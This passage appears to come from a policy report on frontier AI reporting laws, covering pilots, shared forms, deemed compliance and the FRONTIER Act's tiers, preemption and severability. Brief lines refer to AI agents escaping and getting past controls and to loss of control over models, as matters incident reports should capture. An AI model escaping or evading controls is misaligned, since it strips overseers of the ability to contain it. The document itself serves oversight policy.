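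Acting now is the best choice when the reports are worth a lot, and the pilot is best when they are worth less. Waiting for a full agreement is never the best choice in the table, because the pilot is just as likely to lead to one and produces some reports in the meantime. This assumes that a pilot doesn't annoy anyone, which seems reasonable if companies join willingly.

A review date is useful only if it leads to a decision. California's legislature, for example, can ignore the yearly recommendations on SB 53. A stronger clause would require the government to compare the rule with its partners' rules after two years and either propose changes or publish its reasons for making none. A national legislature could also let ministers adopt an internationally agreed definition by regulation, so that the country could join a common rule without a new act. A sunset clause, under which the law expires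 unless legislators renew it, would create more pressure to act, but it would also let opponents end the rule by doing nothing.

Passing a law with a delayed start shows other governments that the country is serious and gives companies a text to prepare for. But if the law begins only when three partners have passed similar rules, any of them can hold it up, and a developer that dislikes it needs to persuade only one government to stall. The statute should therefore set a latest start date. For example, it could take effect once three partners have similar rules or on 1 January 2028, whichever comes first. Half a year's delay would be easier to justify than a full year's. In the starting case, the reports lost in those six months are valued at 1.5, so the delay breaks even if it raises the chance of a common rule from 0.4 to 0.55.

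In a confidential pilot, a few developers would file draft reports for a year without risk of fines. Officials would learn which questions produce useful answers and how many staff they need to read the reports, and could share the results with other governments without naming companies. But the developers with the most to hide would stay out, so the pilot couldn't show how much the industry as a whole leaves unreported. It also needs an end date, or it will become permanent.

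Countries can agree on a shared reporting form much more easily than on a whole law, because each can keep its own thresholds and penalties. Governments can start from existing material, including the OECD's form and the EU's model documentation. In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposed common safety standards and a 72-hour limit for incident reports, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). Six months is optimistic, though, because the Hiroshima form took fifteen. At that pace a country would lose 3.75 of the 6 in the starting case, so it would be better to legislate at once and change the form later.

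A country with many large developers, currently the United States or China, should act now without waiting for allies, and set a review date. The reports it receives are the most useful because it can directly reach the companies' staff, data centres and unreleased models. It also runs little risk of losing access to models made at home, and other governments are likely to copy what it does, as the EU partly did in 2023. A company seems unlikely to relocate thousands of staff and several data centres to avoid a report that costs it less than one day's revenue, though the usual objection is that developers would move abroad.

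A country with no large developer is in a weaker position and should probably treat incident notices and routine reports differently. It can require immediate notice of any incident that affects systems on its territory, because it can't rely on foreign regulators to pass that information on and few companies would leave a market over such a requirement. It has less to gain from acting alone on routine reports, so a pilot or a common form with similar countries makes more sense.

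A small country could also require developers to give it whatever they report to the EU, an option that Smith and colleagues set out for the United States in 2024. Developers would have almost nothing new to write, and the country would benefit from the EU's larger market and lower compute threshold without negotiating for either. But it would get only what the EU collects, which does not include advance notice of most training runs. Some legislators will also dislike a duty that changes whenever the EU amends its rules, and developers will want to know that a small office can protect its copies of their reports.

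Britain falls between these two types. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives British officials more reach than most governments have, but the other leading developers are foreign. A narrow duty to report incidents and near misses, passed in 2027 while ministers negotiate the Manchester Compact, would suit Britain better than a full frontier AI law or another year with no law. It would also let British negotiators show other G20 members a reporting rule that was already working.

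## Making the rules of several jurisdictions fit together

If Britain passes an incident-reporting rule in 2027, it will be at least the sixth government able to demand reports from a large American developer, after the EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. These governments mostly ask about the same models, tests and failures in different words. They can reduce the duplication in several ways, from agreeing on definitions to replacing several laws with one.

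### What duplicate filing costs

Suppose a company's first report takes F hours, and a share s of that work carries over to each further jurisdiction. Every extra report then takes (1 − s)F hours, so n reports take

F + (n − 1)(1 − s)F

With invented inputs of F = 1,000 hours and n = 5 jurisdictions, the company spends 5,000 hours if no work carries over (s = 0) and 1,800 hours if 80% does (s = 0.8). At $150 an hour, the difference is $480,000, which again matters mainly to small developers.

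The value of s depends on which two laws a company is comparing. The three American state laws overlap most, since all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. Suppose that 90% of the work carries over from California to New York and Illinois, but only 40% to the EU and South Korea. The total is then 1,000 + 2 × 100 + 2 × 600 = 2,400 hours. If a federal report of the same length replaced the three state reports, the total would fall only to 2,200. If the EU and South Korea instead changed their forms so that 80% carried over, it would fall to 1,600. These shares are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a federal law would save companies less paperwork than a form shared with other countries.

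Duplicate reporting does the most harm during an incident, when the engineers who must answer regulators' questions are also trying to contain a breach. Accounts written for different offices can also contradict one another, and a regulator might treat a harmless difference as a false statement.

### Tools that keep each law in place

**Shared definitions.** Governments can agree on what a term means while keeping their own thresholds and penalties. For example, they could all define training compute to include the compute used to generate text during reinforcement learning, which can determine whether a model crosses the 10^26-operation threshold. A developer would then calculate its training compute once and compare the figure with every threshold. It would still have to make every filing, but it could reuse more of the work.

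Under a **common form**, each government receives its own copy of a report with the same fields. Medicines regulators in the United States, the EU and Japan agreed on such a format in 2000. A drug company compiles one technical file and adds a section for each region's local requirements. Each regulator still makes its own decision.

Common forms tend to grow because every government wants its own questions included. Suppose one form covers everything that five governments ask and takes 1,600 hours. A company that files in all five places saves 200 hours compared with the 1,800 above, but one that files in only one place spends 600 hours more than before. A short core form with local additions, as for medicines, spares small developers from answering questions their own government never asked.

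A law can allow **deemed compliance**, which treats a company as having met one rule if it has met another that officials judge equivalent. California's SB 53 already does this for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates California law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company that chose it.

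The provision covers only federal rules, so California can't designate the EU's rules. It also doesn't require that California receive a copy of the report filed under the federal rule. A state that uses the option could therefore learn less about incidents, unless it makes receiving a copy a condition of designation.

**Agreements to pass reports on.** Under a 2002 multilateral agreement, a securities regulator can ask its counterpart in another country for records needed in an investigation. More than 120 authorities have joined, and each first had to show that its own law let it obtain and share the information. With a similar agreement for AI, Brussels could have sent California the notice it received about the Hugging Face breach, with no extra work for the developer.

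With a **joint filing point**, a company submits its report once, and a portal sends the relevant parts to each office. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a portal for the cyber incident reports required by several laws on network security, data protection and finance. The EU's cybersecurity agency would run it. A portal is easier to set up within the EU or the United States than between countries, which would have to agree on who hosts it. It would also give a thief one place to find everything, so the host should delete its copy once the recipients have theirs.

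### Forms and networks that already exist

The reporting form that the OECD manages for the G7's Hiroshima Process is the closest thing to a common routine report. Its seven parts cover subjects such as risk assessment, security and governance. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in spring 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and many Japanese companies, but no Chinese developers.

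The answers in a Hiroshima report are public, but nobody audits them, and they describe how a company works in general. An official could not learn from them when a particular model finished training or how it performed on a hacking test. No reporting law appears to accept a Hiroshima report as compliance. The report could still serve as the company governance section of a common form, which changes slowly and needs little adjustment from country to country.

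The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025, with 29 criteria, only seven of them mandatory. It covers incidents involving every kind of AI, from biased hiring tools to car crashes. Because it is so broad, it is useful for national statistics but omits much of what an investigator needs after an AI agent escapes, such as which controls it got past and what access it had. The European Commission has said it wants its guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to align with the framework. No government appears to have legally required frontier developers to use it for their reports.

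The international network of AI institutes, launched in November 2024 with ten members, works on testing. Several institutes test the same model and compare their methods, and have found that small differences in method can change a result. This work could eventually let one country's officials rely on a test done in another, which would save far more work than merging two forms. But many of the institutes are not regulators, and the network has no authority to receive companies' filings.

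In 2024, Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, compared the documentation requirements in eight policy frameworks. A comparison like this is the right way to start on a common form, because it shows which questions already match. But this one predates the American state laws and the EU's Code of Practice, so a government would have to repeat it with the current rules.

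### The lesson from cyber incident reports

American officials have already tried to merge a much larger set of forms. In 2023 a council led by the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more proposed ones. It recommended a model definition, model deadlines and a model form, but it couldn't make the agencies adopt them. Some agencies would have had to rewrite their regulations, and others needed Congress to change the law.

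The 2022 act on critical infrastructure has a form of deemed compliance. A company need not report to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, if it gives another agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time. The two agencies must also have signed an agreement to share the reports. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule that would put the whole reporting system into effect.

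In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators in the largest economies, published a common format for reporting incidents at financial firms. The format has 99 items, 51 of them optional, and national authorities may adopt all, part or none of it. There is little evidence yet of how much work it saves, and the board plans to review its use in 2027.

Both efforts produced a reasonable form, but no office was obliged to accept it. Legislators writing AI reporting laws can create that obligation by giving the office that receives the reports a deadline, perhaps a year, to accept the common form or publish its reasons for refusing. This should be easier than it was for the cyber agencies, because only a handful of offices receive reports on frontier AI so far.

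### The FRONTIER Act

The strongest tool is a single law that displaces the others, and the United States is considering one. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with four colleagues from both parties. The bill would create three tiers of developers, and each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it.

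| Tier | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | A model card for each release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework; a yearly independent audit; registration; summaries of risks from internal use |
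| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The spending test would change which companies have the heavier duties. A company with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in development spending earns too little for California's heavier tier but would be a large developer under the bill. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on development over three years would be a large developer in California but not under the bill.

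Most of the reports resemble California's, with some improvements. Companies would have to publish model cards in a machine-readable format and send the government an unredacted copy of anything they redact. The 72 hours would start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would therefore probably have been reportable if the agents ran on a model above the compute threshold, although the bill doesn't define loss of control.

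The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that goes well beyond reporting.

The verifiers are the most novel part of the bill. They would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, while the yearly auditor would mainly check whether the company had followed its own framework. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, supports the verifiers because they would draw on specialists and competition outside government, with the Commerce Department setting the licensing criteria. The developer would still choose and pay both the verifier and the auditor, though the bill has rules on conflicts of interest.

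The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced and lists no later action as of September. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to deal with the larger dangers of AI before the November elections. There is no sign of a vote since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

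The next attempt may differ. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have been working on a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the new Congress to seek heavier regulation but notes that it would have to survive a presidential veto.

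### The argument over preemption

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set terms for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets of this restriction.

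*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the clause as stopping states from passing new laws. If it stops only new laws, the three existing acts might survive, which is the opposite of what the sponsors intend. Congress could settle this by naming the three acts in the bill.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The three existing state laws are similar, but another twenty states could each add an audit or a different definition. A federal office could also work more easily with the intelligence agencies than a state emergency office can. The president probably won't sign a bill without preemption, since the White House asked Congress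 in March to override burdensome state AI laws, as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports.

According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed a version of the same idea called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build the federal law from recent and pending state laws. This would keep what the states have learned so far, but it leaves open who would fix gaps found later.

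Opponents worry most about the preemption of state laws. The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have imposed a three-year block on state laws on developing AI models in general. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, while Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry and labour groups also objected, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

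The July bill covers fewer subjects, which won over some critics. The consumer group Public Knowledge now supports it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In a statement republished by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised the narrower preemption and the audit provisions. But the bill also drops the three-year limit, so the narrower ban would be permanent.

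The ban on state incident rules also covers more than the federal duty that would replace them, because it applies to safety or security incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Larkfield would not have to report incidents involving Heron 2, which was trained with 4.8 × 10^25 operations, to the federal government, and no state could require it to report them. California could not adopt the amendment that Wiener and OpenAI want if that amendment covered smaller models.

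This gap would widen over time because more efficient training keeps reducing the compute that a dangerous capability requires, and the bill lets the new federal office raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Congress should let the office move the threshold in either direction and limit the ban to developers with a federal duty.

### Severability and timing

The bill has no severability clause, which would tell courts what happens to the rest of the act if they strike down part of it. Courts usually presume that the rest of a statute survives, as the Supreme Court did in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). If a court accepts the First Amendment objection and blocks the federal duty to publish risk assessments, the ban on state laws would probably stay in force even though the federal duty was gone.

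A standard severability clause would make this worse, because courts would keep whatever they hadn't struck down. Congress needs a clause that ends the ban in any area where a court has blocked the federal duty. Developers might object that this would bring back the patchwork of state rules overnight. A six-month transition period would meet that concern without leaving the area permanently unregulated.

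A similar gap could open without a lawsuit. The ban would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, but the government would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If the ban covers the existing state acts, there could be no working system for incident reports at either the state or federal level for up to six months. The ban should start in each area only when the federal duty does.

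The office that has to meet these deadlines may also be slow to start. According to the LessWrong post, the bill creates it in a single line of its definitions, as an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill appropriates no money for the office, and the fees it authorises cover only the cost of registration. California's office, by contrast, has already been receiving reports for a year.

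Congress could set a federal minimum instead, as it did for the privacy of medical records, and let states go further. Developers would still have to watch for stricter state rules, but failing to fund the federal reporting office would do less damage if states could keep running their own systems.

### What harmonising can lose

Where rules differ, developers often find it simplest to prepare for the strictest one. A company that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours will have the facts ready well before California's later deadline. If the two states agreed on seven days, New York would get its report later and California would gain little. Similarly, if the EU and the American states settled on a compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, the EU would lose the reports it now gets on a model trained with 2 × 10^25. An agreement can avoid these losses by setting a minimum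 and letting members ask for more, though some duplication would remain.

Governments also lose the chance to compare different rules. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and officials elsewhere could see whether auditors find anything that companies had missed. A federal law passed in 2027 could displace the Illinois requirement before it produced any reports. Still, the usual argument for state experiments is weaker here than for schools or minimum wages, because the same few developers operate in every state. If they report more honestly after Illinois begins its audits, their reports to California will improve too, and California can't then serve as a comparison.

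The most serious loss is the chance that a second regulator will notice what the first one missed. Suppose two offices each have a 60% chance of spotting a misleading report, and their judgements are independent. The chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.4² = 84%, compared with 60% for a single office. These percentages are invented, and real offices are never fully independent. If both read the same answers to the same form, they will both miss whatever the form doesn't cover.

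It is useful for governments to ask developers different questions, as well as to have different people read the answers. If the EU had adopted California's definition of an incident to keep the rules uniform, perhaps neither government would have received a report of the Hugging Face breach.

The FRONTIER Act would still allow a second reader for some reports. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and the summaries on internal use, and could sue developers on their own unless the federal government had already done so. But they would depend on federal officials to forward the reports and write the questions, and most have no staff who can assess a frontier model. Congress could let each participating state send its copies to a technical office of its choice and ask the developer follow-up questions directly.
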